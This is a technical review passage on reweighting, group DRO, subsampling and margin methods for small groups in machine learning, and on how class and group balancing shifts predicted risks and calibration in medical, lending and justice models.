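Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that penalties and early stopping do not help a small group by themselves. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, with four groups formed by sex and hair colour. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. After full training without group weights, the network classified at least 99.9% of each group's training examples correctly. On new photographs, its overall error was 5.2%, but its worst-group error was 58.9%. A stronger L2 penalty raised the worst-group error to 62.2%, and early stopping raised it to 75.0%. A network that cannot fit every example makes most of its mistakes in the smallest groups, where they add least to the average loss. Restricting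 the network therefore helps those groups only if they are also given more weight.

### Raising the weight of the group with the highest loss

Sagawa and colleagues' own method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), adjusts the weights during training, aiming to minimise the largest group loss. Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats the following steps.

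1. Draw an example and compute its loss. Let g be its group.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the example's loss, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, the majority's loss is 0.2, the minority's is 1.0, and η = 0.1. If both weights are updated at every step, the ratio of the minority's weight to the majority's grows by a factor of e^0.08, or about 1.08, per step, regardless of the groups' sizes. After 20 steps at these losses, the minority has 83% of the total weight. Its weight grows more slowly as its loss falls, and weight shifts back to the majority if the majority's loss becomes higher.

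Group DRO also needs a restricted network, because if a network fits every training example, all the group losses are close to zero, including the largest. The table gives the results on CelebA.

| Training | Overall error, ordinary | Overall error, group DRO | Worst-group error, ordinary | Worst-group error, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, usual penalty | 5.2% | 5.3% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
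| Strong L2 penalty | 4.2% | 6.5% | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| Early stopping | 5.4% | 8.2% | 75.0% | 11.7% |

With full training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, group DRO lowered the worst-group error from 40.0% to 23.1% even with full training.

Performance also tends to drop more from training to test data in small groups. On Waterbirds, with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, a group of 56 examples gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,498 gets 0.03, so training pushes the small group's loss lower. This reduced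 the worst-group error from 15.4% to 9.5% on Waterbirds and from 13.3% to 12.2% on CelebA.

They also compared group DRO with fixed inverse-frequency weights, tuning the penalty and stopping point for each method.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.3% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| CelebA | 52.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| MultiNLI | 33.6% | 35.2% | 22.3% |

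Inverse-frequency weights achieved most of group DRO's improvement in worst-group error on the two image datasets, but slightly increased that error on MultiNLI, the language dataset, where they seem to have favoured the rarest group at the expense of the others. When losses are convex, as in Martinez and colleagues' analysis, some fixed weights would do as well as group DRO, but a developer would have to solve the group DRO problem to find them. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example in which no fixed weights do as well.

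### Making the groups equal in size

A developer can balance groups by changing the sample instead of the loss. One method draws from each group with equal probability, repeating examples from the smaller groups. On average, this is the same as inverse-frequency weighting, so its effect can fade in the same way. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the size of the smallest.

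Discarding examples can move even the maximum-margin boundary. If the healthy patient at x = 0 in the blood marker example were discarded, and the next healthy patient were at −0.4, the halfway point would move from 0.5 to 0.3 and stay there. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling a class changed their networks' predictions, but weighting the loss to counteract the resulting imbalance did not.

Subsampling to equalise the four CelebA groups leaves only 5,548 examples, or 3.4% of the original number. The benchmark study *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* nevertheless found that subsampling did about as well as more complicated methods. The table gives the study's worst-group errors. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not, with groups that depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or race.

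| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.3% | 14.5% | 32.4% | 38.7% |
| Equal-probability sampling | 15.7% | 12.4% | 30.4% | 28.0% |
| Subsampling | 14.4% | 10.9% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| Group DRO | 13.1% | 12.9% | 22.0% | 30.1% |

The three methods that use group labels are statistically indistinguishable except on MultiNLI, where group DRO is clearly better, as Sagawa and colleagues also found. According to the benchmark study, this is because the misleading clue in MultiNLI, words such as "never", occurs in only a small share of the sentences, so full balancing discards a lot of useful data to remove a minor problem.

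Ordinary training had a worst-group error of 20.3% on CelebA here, compared with 52.2% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Both studies chose the stopping point by worst-group error on held-out data, but the later study also searched over more settings, including the learning rate and batch size, which probably explains much of the difference. Choosing by overall accuracy instead of worst-group error raised the average worst-group error by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 points for subsampling. Group labels in the held-out data can therefore matter more than the choice of training method.

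The methods differ more when the network is less restricted. With only a weak penalty and no early stopping, the average worst-group error rose by 12 points for equal-probability sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. Subsampling was also about seven times faster per epoch than group DRO.

Sampling groups with equal probability and stopping early is a mild form of subsampling. In one epoch on CelebA, about 40,700 draws come from each group. Each image of a blond man appears about 29 times on average, but only about 43% of the 71,629 images of women who are not blond appear.

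Theoretical results partly explain why discarding data to balance groups can help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing lowers the worst-group error of maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large group is likely to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and a maximum-margin boundary depends on such examples. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar benefit for a simplified network that predicts numbers, when the two groups have the same distribution of inputs but different relationships between inputs and outcomes.

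### Requiring larger margins for the minority

Subsampling makes a lasting change by discarding data. A developer can instead keep all the data and change the loss so that the minority's examples must end up farther from the boundary. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, multiply each person's score by a group factor f_g inside the exponential:

loss = e^(−f_g × m).

With a smaller factor, the loss shrinks more slowly as the margin grows, so training has to push the margin further to reach the same loss. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fully trained network approaches a solution in which each group's margin is at least proportional to 1/f_g. In the blood marker example, setting f = 1 for the majority and f = ½ for the minority would require the minority's margin to be twice as large, which would put the cutoff at 1/3 however long training lasted.

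When the groups are outcome classes, they recommend, based on their analysis, factors proportional to √n_g. If one of two classes is 5% of the data, its margin should be √19, or about 4.4, times as large as the other's. In an image-recognition task where some classes had 100 times as many examples as others, the worst-class error was 78.5% with ordinary training, 66.8% with weights and 42.8% with a different margin for each class. When the ratio was 10 instead of 100, the error was similar with weights (28.7%) and margins (27.3%).

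The square-root rule does not apply to groups defined by both an outcome and an attribute, because the best factor for them also depends on how informative the relevant inputs are and how easily the network can learn from them. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the factor. Their method had a worst-group error of 10.9% on CelebA, compared with 17.9% for weighting and 11.7% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, group DRO did slightly better, with 22.3% against 24.1%.

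Larger margins for the minority worsen performance on the majority, and Lai and Muthukumar (2024) quantify this effect in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*. They study a linear model with more inputs than training examples. One misleading input usually agrees with the outcome in the majority but disagrees with it in the minority. The model fits every training example exactly, and the margin adjustments rescale the score that each group's examples must reach.

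When the misleading input is about as strong as the genuine one, a group's error behaves like e^(−cK), where c depends on the strength of the inputs and the size of the model. Of the n training examples, n_g belong to the group and n − n_g to the other group.

- Without adjustments, K = n_g²/n.
- With adjustments in inverse proportion to group size, K = n_g(n − n_g)/n for both groups.

With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, K is 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority without adjustments. With adjustments, it is 9.5 for both, a 19-fold fall for the majority and a 19-fold rise for the minority, so the majority's error rises and the minority's falls. The formula holds only up to constants, so it doesn't predict exact error rates. In the paper's simulations, stronger adjustments left the majority worse served than the minority.

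### Does a larger network make things worse?

Findings differ on whether larger networks are less accurate for small groups. Maity and colleagues cite experiments by Sagawa and others in which growing a network beyond the size needed to fit all the training data increased the error on minority groups. They also cite experiments by Pham and others in which larger networks helped or did no harm. In Maity and colleagues' own theory, larger networks improve or stabilise predictions for the minority.

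The results conflict partly because they concern different problems. In Sagawa's experiments, one input predicts the outcome well for the majority but is misleading for the minority. A large network can rely on that input and memorise the few minority examples that contradict it, but memorising them does not improve its predictions for new minority members. The theory of Maity and colleagues has no such input, only groups in which inputs relate to outcomes differently.

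The effect of network size also depends on the training method. Lu and colleagues varied the width of a network trained on CelebA. With group weighting, the worst-group error was lowest (15.0%) at a narrow width of 20, whereas with group-dependent margins it was lowest (13.3%) at 100, the largest width they tried. Size seems to harm small groups mainly when the training method lets the network memorise them easily.

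### Heart rates and balanced groups

Most of these benchmarks were designed around misleading clues, and several of their groups are not demographic. In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) compared inverse-frequency weights with a version of group DRO for predicting heart rate from light-sensor recordings. They fine-tuned a network of 19 million parameters that had been pretrained on intensive-care data. The table gives average errors in beats per minute when the training and test recordings came from the same dataset. The figures are medians, so the gaps are not exact differences between the errors shown.

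| Dataset | Method | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | No weights | 11.54 | 8.40 | 3.15 |
| | Inverse-frequency | 11.54 | 8.40 | 3.13 |
| | Group DRO | 10.96 | 10.79 | 0.18 |
| Intensive care | No weights | 11.40 | 8.77 | 2.62 |
| | Inverse-frequency | 11.43 | 8.75 | 2.68 |
| | Group DRO | 12.19 | 10.87 | 1.32 |
| Wristband | No weights | 4.55 | 4.06 | 0.49 |
| | Inverse-frequency | 4.45 | 4.15 | 0.30 |
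| | Group DRO | 6.20 | 5.78 | 0.42 |

Inverse-frequency weights changed little, as expected, because the groups were close in size. Even in the intensive-care data, where women contributed 62.3% of the recordings, men's recordings were weighted only about 1.65 times as heavily as women's. Group DRO narrowed the gaps mostly by making predictions worse for the sex with the lower error. On the smartphone data, men's error fell by about 0.6 beats and women's rose by 2.4. On the other two datasets, both sexes had higher errors than without weights.

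Panchumarthi and colleagues also trained on each dataset and tested on the others. The gap narrowed in only three of the six transfers with inverse-frequency weights and two of the six with group DRO, although they write that the methods consistently reduced the gaps. A narrower gap was also not always an improvement. When the model was trained on intensive care data and tested on smartphone data, group DRO reduced the gap from 4.9 to 2.0 beats, but the overall error rose from 18.7 to 37.0. In the reverse direction, group DRO widened the gap from 0.85 to 1.9 beats but lowered the error for both sexes by at least 4 beats.

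These results contradict Sagawa and colleagues' less directly than the shared name suggests, because the two methods update the group weights differently. *FairTune* rescales the group losses so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0, then gives each group a weight of 1 plus a constant times its rescaled loss. With two groups, the one with the higher loss always gets the full extra weight, even if the losses are almost equal, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' weights depend on the size of the difference. These experiments also had no tiny group whose examples the network could memorise, which is the problem group DRO solved on CelebA.

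Equal group sizes may not be best when the task is harder for one group. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) varied the proportions of men and women in the training data for two tasks, recognising blond hair in CelebA and detecting lung opacity in chest X-rays. With equal numbers, the hair-colour network was less accurate for men. Training on 80% men and 20% women reduced the accuracy gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45 points. For the X-rays, the best mix was 40% men and 60% women, although the gap with equal numbers was already small. Because they chose these mixes after trying several, the gains may be partly due to chance.

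This finding differs from the success of equal groups in the earlier benchmark study because the two studies balanced different things. In the original CelebA data, blond hair is much rarer among men, and equalising the four combinations of sex and hair colour removes that misleading association. Claucich and colleagues removed it before they varied the share of men, by selecting equal numbers of each combination. The remaining difference came from how hard the task was for each sex or how varied each sex's photographs were, and they acknowledge that they could not separate these two causes.

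They also tested ensembles, which need no group weights. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, which reduces the error caused by random variation in training. With 20 networks and the 80–20 mix on CelebA, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women. This narrowed the gap between the groups but required training and running 20 networks instead of one.

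## How weights on group and outcome shift predicted risks

Weights can lose their effect in a large network because it can fit every training example. A logistic regression with a few inputs usually can't, so weights still change its predictions, and a short derivation shows by how much.

A logistic regression adds up contributions from the inputs to get a person's log-odds. The odds of an outcome with risk r are r/(1 − r), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 10% has log-odds of log(1/9), or −2.20. The model is correctly specified if the true log-odds are a sum of the same form.

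Consider members of one group who have the same inputs and a true risk r. Suppose the developer gives a weight of w₊ to group members with a positive outcome and w₋ to those with a negative outcome. The positives then have a total weight proportional to r × w₊ and the negatives one proportional to (1 − r) × w₋, so

weighted log-odds = true log-odds + log(w₊/w₋).

The added term, the shift, is the same for everyone in the group, whatever their other inputs. If group membership is an input, a correctly specified model can reproduce the shift by changing only the constant it adds for each group. With a large sample and no penalty on the coefficients, training produces this result.

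### Three weightings compared

Suppose the minority is 20% of the population and has a base rate of 13.5%, while the majority's base rate is 10%. Then 107 of every 1,000 people have the outcome. The table gives the weights under three schemes.

| | Minority, positive | Minority, negative | Majority, positive | Majority, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per 1,000 | 27 | 173 | 80 | 720 |
| Weights by group alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
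| Weights that make group and outcome independent | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Weights that equalise all four cells | 9.26 | 1.45 | 3.13 | 0.35 |

The inverse-frequency weights of the earlier sections depend only on group. Positives and negatives in the same group get the same weight, so w₊/w₋ is 1 and the shift is log 1 = 0.

The next scheme comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Each person's weight is

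P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome),

the share of people who would have that combination if group and outcome were independent, divided by the share who do have it. Write b for the overall base rate and b_g for the group's. The weight is b/b_g for the group's positives and (1 − b)/(1 − b_g) for its negatives, so the shift is

log-odds of b − log-odds of b_g.

For the minority this is −2.12 − (−1.86) = −0.26, and for the majority it is −2.12 − (−2.20) = +0.08.

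Equalising all four cells means weighting each person by 1/P(group and outcome). The shift is then log((1 − b_g)/b_g), which is +1.86 for the minority and +2.20 for the majority. Sagawa and colleagues defined their CelebA groups by sex and hair colour, so their inverse-frequency weights were of this kind. The term "inverse-frequency weights" can therefore refer to weights that leave predicted risks unchanged as well as weights that shift everyone's substantially.

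| Weighting | Minority shift | A minority risk of 13.5% becomes | A minority risk of 55% becomes | True risk needed for a yes, minority | True risk needed for a yes, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group alone | 0 | 13.5% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Kamiran and Calders | −0.26 | 10.7% | 48% | 56.6% | 48.1% |
| Equal cells | +1.86 | 50% | 89% | 13.5% | 10% |

The last two columns assume that the model answers yes when its predicted risk is at least 50%. Under Kamiran and Calders' weights, a minority member with a true risk of 55% gets a no, while a majority member with a true risk of 49% gets a yes. Weighting the cells equally produces many more positive predictions in both groups, but a minority member still needs a higher true risk than a majority member to get a yes. Both schemes change the difference in log-odds between the groups by 0.34. Equal cells also add 2.12 to everyone's log-odds,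 which is the shift from balancing outcomes over the whole population.

### What Kamiran and Calders' weights were for

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants. Employers hired four of the five men and two of the five women. Since 60% of all applicants were hired, three of each sex would have been hired if hiring were independent of sex. The weights are 1.5 for hired women, 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for hired men and 2 for rejected men. Each sex then has a total weight of five, of which three belongs to those hired.

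In this example the positive outcome is a benefit, and past discrimination may have determined who received it. Kamiran and Calders also wanted to keep the overall share of positive predictions the same, because jobs or loans may be limited, and to use group membership only during training. In a hospital that predicts illness from accurate records, however, a positive outcome means that someone needs care, and lowering the predicted risk for the group with more illness can lead to more missed cases.

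### Who loses when the minority has the higher risk

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this effect in simulations. They varied one group's share of the population (20% or 50%) and its base rate (7%, 10% or 13.5%), while keeping the other group's base rate at 10%. For each of the six combinations, they generated 10,000 people, trained models on 7,000 of them with and without Kamiran and Calders' weights, and tested them on the other 3,000. They repeated this 3,000 times. The models' inputs were group membership and three other variables, which had the same distribution in both groups. The models classified a person as positive at a predicted risk of 50% or more.

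The table gives the results for logistic regression when the minority was 20% of the population and had the higher base rate. The majority's false negative rates are calculated from the published gaps.

| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, positive predictions | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Majority, positive predictions | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Minority, false negative rate | 30.7% | 36.8% |
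| Majority, false negative rate | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| Gap in false negative rates | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

The rise in the minority's false negative rate accounted for 74% of the narrowing of the gap and meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would see a large improvement. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects to parity measures that a developer can satisfy by levelling down. Here the levelling down was partial, because the majority gained. In a population of 10,000, the model missed about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority.

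Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it did not reveal the transfer. The minority's own error rate would barely have revealed it either, so an evaluator has to check the false negative rate. Per 10,000 minority members, the weighted model made 154 fewer positive predictions. If 82 of those would have been correct, the model missed 82 more positive cases but avoided 72 false alarms, so the group's error rate rose by only 10 errors per 10,000, or 0.1 points.

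Accuracy changes so little because the predictions that change are uncertain ones. A minority member whose prediction changes from yes to no has a true risk between 50% and 56.6%, so either answer is wrong about half the time. Kamiran and Calders expected this. They proved that for a perfect predictor, narrowing the gap in positive predictions by one point lowers accuracy by at least α points, where α is the minority's share. They also noted that a predictor with risk scores can change its least certain answers first, losing little accuracy.

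### Why small groups move furthest

The weights move each group's log-odds towards those of the overall base rate, b = (1 − α)b0 + αb1, which is closer to the larger group's base rate. The minority's base rate differs from b by (1 − α)|b1 − b0| and the majority's by α|b1 − b0|, which are 2.8 and 0.7 points in the example. The ratio of these differences, (1 − α)/α, is also the relative weight in the group-balanced error, although Kamiran and Calders' weights leave each group's total weight unchanged.

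Ionescu and colleagues' results follow the same order.

| Share of the population in the higher-risk group | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate | More missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed gap due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

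The middle row has ranges because it covers two simulations, one with a base rate of 13.5% in the higher-risk group and one with a base rate of 10%. The shifts were nearly equal, but the increase in missed cases also depends on how many of a group's positive cases are near the threshold.

A small group gains most from the weights when its base rate is lower than the larger group's. When the minority's base rate was 7%, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 percentage points, and the gap between the groups shrank from 15.8 to 2.6 points. With equal base rates, the weights changed false negative rates by 0.1 points or less.

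Ionescu and colleagues describe the weights as an implicit demographic parity intervention. That is accurate for the weighted training data, but the gap in positive predictions fell by only about half, from 4.1 to 2.1 points, when the minority had the higher risk. In the simulation, a minority member's log-odds were 0.7 higher than those of a majority member with the same other inputs. The derivation shows that the weights remove only the difference between the log-odds of the two base rates. That difference was 0.34, smaller than 0.7 because the other inputs vary widely within each group. The remaining 0.36 is about half of the original difference.

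Ionescu and colleagues found the same result with ordinary logistic regression and five other models: a logistic regression with a penalty, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Weighting raised the higher-risk minority's false negative rate under all six, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With the decision tree, the two groups' false negative rates differed by 0.3 points before weighting and by 4.3 points after it, with the minority's rate higher. The tree also departed from the pattern for group size, since the rise was almost the same for a group that made up half of the population (4.4 points) as for a minority (4.5 points).

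These numbers come from simulated people, with one yes-or-no outcome, two groups and correct records of who had the outcome. If records miss many of a group's cases, raising its predicted risk may correct an error. The study did not compare the weights with other methods or vary the 50% threshold, which is high for many medical decisions. With a threshold of 10%, the same shift would mean that a minority member needs a true risk of about 12.6% to get a yes.

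### Predicted risks after balanced training

A shift in log-odds also makes predicted risks differ from how often the outcome occurs. Under Kamiran and Calders' weights, minority members with a predicted risk of 48% have the outcome 55% of the time. The equal-cell weights cause much larger errors, mostly because they balance outcomes. Developers of clinical models often balance outcomes without considering groups, and studies of those models have examined the effect on calibration.

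Resampling is the usual way to balance outcomes. Undersampling discards negatives until the outcomes are equally common, oversampling repeats positives, and SMOTE creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. Training on every positive and a random fraction k of the negatives multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by 1/k at every combination of inputs. With a base rate of 10%, balancing requires k = 1/9, so a risk of 10% becomes 50% and a risk of 30% becomes 79%.

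The calibration intercept measures such errors. It is the amount an evaluator must add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average, so a negative intercept means the predictions are too high. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the intercept in models that predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, later retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. The table compares some of their results with the shift the formula predicts.

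| Prediction and model | Base rate in training | Expected shift | Intercept, original data | Intercept, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer, logistic regression | 19.2% | +1.44 | 0.06 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | +2.08 | 0.05 | −2.05 to −2.12 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | +3.18 | −0.20 | −1.81 to −3.42 |

The two logistic regressions match the formula closely. For the boosted trees, SMOTE caused a much smaller shift than the other two methods.

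Andersen and colleagues found that, across their datasets, models ranked patients about as well or slightly worse after balancing, while the Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. One exception was a model predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, which ranked patients better after undersampling but had much worse calibration.

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion by simulating 18 situations with six kinds of model. Balanced training generally led to overestimated risks. Its effect on ranking depended on the model, and it improved ranking for support vector machines. Random forests with oversampling stayed well calibrated in many of the simulations, but not in a test on intensive-care records.

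Tree-based models can respond less to weights than the formula implies. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets and measured the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.052 without balancing, 0.058 with outcome weights, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. Liu infers that changing the data widens the gap, whereas changing the training objective has little effect. But oversampling by repeating examples has the same effect on average as weighting them, and the two gave similar results here. A more likely explanation, at least for the random forests, is that trees that fit almost every training example respond little to weights, as large networks do.

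The worst result came from a dataset in which 1.4% of examples were positive. Undersampling left about 50 training examples and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the small sample, because another sample of that size gave almost the same error. However, the second sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balancing.

### Recalibrating

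Recalibration converts a model's predictions into risks that fit the real population. After undersampling, the developer knows k and can simply add log k to the log-odds. In terms of the model's prediction q, the corrected risk is

kq/(1 − q + kq).

In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on records from a stroke trial. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the balanced models and ranked patients equally well.

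The formula corrects only the change in the outcome mix. Liu found that it fails after SMOTE, because artificial positives also change which inputs are typical of positive cases. The alternative is to learn a correction from held-out people with the real mix of outcomes. In Liu's experiments, this reduced the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, which was lower than the error without any balancing, but it required setting aside 30% of the training data.

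Platt scaling, a common way to learn the correction, fits a logistic regression with the model's prediction q as its only input. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this cannot fully correct a model that fits the undersampled data perfectly. For such a model, the true log-odds equal the log-odds of q plus a constant, log k, but Platt scaling assumes that they are a linear function of q itself. Using the log-odds of q as the input solves this problem. For models with other errors, Phelps and colleagues recommend also replacing the straight line with a flexible curve.

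Correcting only the average prediction can leave individual risks wrong. When Carriero and colleagues adjusted the intercept, the average prediction became correct, but models that had overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones continued to do so. Even after this adjustment, models trained on balanced data were rarely better calibrated than models trained on the original data.

Undoing weights that depend on group requires a separate correction for each group. After Kamiran and Calders' weighting, the developer would have to add 0.26 to the minority's log-odds and subtract 0.08 from the majority's. In a correctly specified logistic regression, these corrections restore the unweighted model's risks and decisions, apart from sampling variation. Recalibrating such a model within each group therefore cancels the effect of the weighting.

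### Moving the threshold instead

A developer who wants different decisions can change the threshold without changing the predicted risks. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed this with the ovarian tumours. At a threshold of 50%, a logistic regression trained on the original data found 31% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the benign tumours. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the base rate in the training data, had about the same effect as balancing the data. With either method, the models found 69% to 75% of the cancers and cleared 74% to 78% of the benign tumours, but only the models trained on the original data gave reliable risks.

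The balanced models' predicted risks could mislead a doctor who applied a clinically chosen threshold to them. At thresholds of 30% or more, the models' net benefit was negative, so by that measure operating on nobody would have been better. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that an uneven mix of outcomes is not a problem in itself.

Separate thresholds for each group can also reproduce the effect of weights on group and outcome. Applying thresholds of 56.6% to the minority and 48.1% to the majority in the unweighted model gives the same decisions as Kamiran and Calders' weights with a common threshold of 50%. The policy is easier to question when it is stated as two thresholds. A hospital would have to explain why a minority patient needs a predicted risk 8.5 percentage points higher than a majority patient does to get the same care, when the costs of errors, which can determine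 a threshold, may be the same for both.

Flores and colleagues point out that a model can support the best decisions at one threshold even if its predicted risks are wrong away from that threshold, as long as it puts people on the correct side of it. Calibration over a wider range matters when doctors tell patients their risks or when the threshold may change.

There are still reasons to weight. Unlike changing a threshold, weighting can change the order in which a misspecified model ranks people. Small risks may also be hard to learn accurately. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) analyses training on the original data and then converting the predictions to the risks that a balanced population would have. Its upper bound on the error after conversion is √((1 − b)/2)/b times the error before it, where b is the base rate. This is about 6.7 times at a base rate of 10% and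 70 times at 1%. The paper therefore presents a trade-off between the simplicity of conversion and the accuracy of rebalancing. However, the actual error may grow less than the bound allows, and the clinical studies found little evidence that rebalancing helps.

Group-specific thresholds also require group membership at the time of prediction, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid and which the law may forbid.

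### Risks from a group-blind model

A model without group membership as an input can't give each group its own shift, so even weights that depend only on group can change its predicted risks. In the earlier calibration example, 80 majority and 20 minority patients all had a predicted risk of 30%. This was right on average, but the true rates were 25% for the majority patients and 50% for the minority patients. Suppose an unweighted group-blind model made those predictions because all 100 patients have the same inputs. If the minority is 20% of the hospital's patients, inverse-frequency weights give the two sets of patients equal influence, and the predicted risk rises to 37.5%.

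That figure is the risk in an imaginary population in which the two groups are equally large. It is wrong for the hospital's actual patients with these inputs, and for each group separately. No constant correction works for every patient, because how much the weights change the predicted risk depends on the minority's share and the two groups' risks at each combination of inputs. Where both groups have the same risk, the weights don't change the prediction. Recalibration on the hospital's own patients can make the predictions right on average at each predicted risk, but these 100 people would still all get the same predicted risk.

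The effect of Kamiran and Calders' weights on a group-blind model depends on how well the inputs reveal group membership. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, the inputs reveal nothing about it. When majority members with certain inputs have a risk of 50%, minority members with the same inputs have a risk of 67%. A flexible group-blind model would predict about 53.4% for all of them, with or without the weights. Inputs in real data usually reveal more. On the Adult census data, Kamiran and Calders found that a decision tree's gap in positive predictions between men and women was 16.5 points with sex as an input and 16.7 points without it. When inputs are this informative, the weights can shift a group-blind model's predictions, but the shift depends on each person's inputs, so a man whose record resembles those of most women receives much of the shift meant for women.

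## Use in medicine, lending and criminal justice

Whether a shift in predicted risk helps or harms a group depends on what a positive prediction leads to. In medicine it usually leads to care, so the people most harmed are often those whose illness the predictor misses. In lending, a prediction that someone will repay leads to a loan. In criminal justice, a prediction that someone will reoffend can lead to detention, so a false positive can result in the detention of someone who would not have reoffended. The table gives cost ratios from these fields and the threshold each one implies.

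| Decision | Cost ratio | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour | One missed cancer = 9 unnecessary operations | Operate at a 10% risk of cancer |
| Screening for diabetes | One missed case = about 66 unnecessary screenings | Screen at a 1.5% risk |
| Approving a loan | One default = 5 repaid loans | Lend at an 83% chance of repayment |
| Convicting a defendant | One innocent person convicted = 10 guilty people freed | Convict at a 91% chance of guilt |

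The surgical ratio comes from the guidance that Van Calster and colleagues discuss, and the diabetes ratio follows from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' assumption about who benefits from screening. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the lending ratio, which matches the German credit dataset. The last ratio comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Unlike the relative weight in the group-balanced error, these ratios do not depend on the size of a demographic group.

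### Medicine

Group weighting had little effect in the largest comparison on hospital records. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions using records of 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals and two smaller intensive-care databases. They compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, equal sampling of groups, choosing a model by its performance on the worst-served group, and several versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these methods did better than ordinary training for any group.

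One exception was Black patients' predicted risk of dying in hospital. Under ordinary training, these predictions differed from the estimated true risks by 0.65 percentage points on average, compared with 0.27 points for all patients. Equal sampling reduced the difference for Black patients by 0.35 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.89).

Equal sampling gave each Black patient about 13.6 times the weight of a white patient. But the Stanford models were flexible, had many training examples, and took race, sex and age as inputs, so group weights should barely change the best predictor. The study could also have missed moderate improvements. Black patients were 3.9% of the Stanford data and 2% of them died, so the test set contained only about 41 of their deaths. Pfohl and colleagues add that weighting might help more with simpler models or smaller datasets.

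Weights that depend on both group and outcome can have much larger effects. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) applied Kamiran and Calders' weights to the records of 366,825 Americans receiving medication for opioid addiction. The models predicted who would leave treatment early. A false negative can mean a missed chance to offer support, and a false positive unnecessary monitoring. The table shows the difference in false positive rates between Black and white patients.

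| Model | Gap without weights | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Random forest | 25.3 points | 4.5 points |
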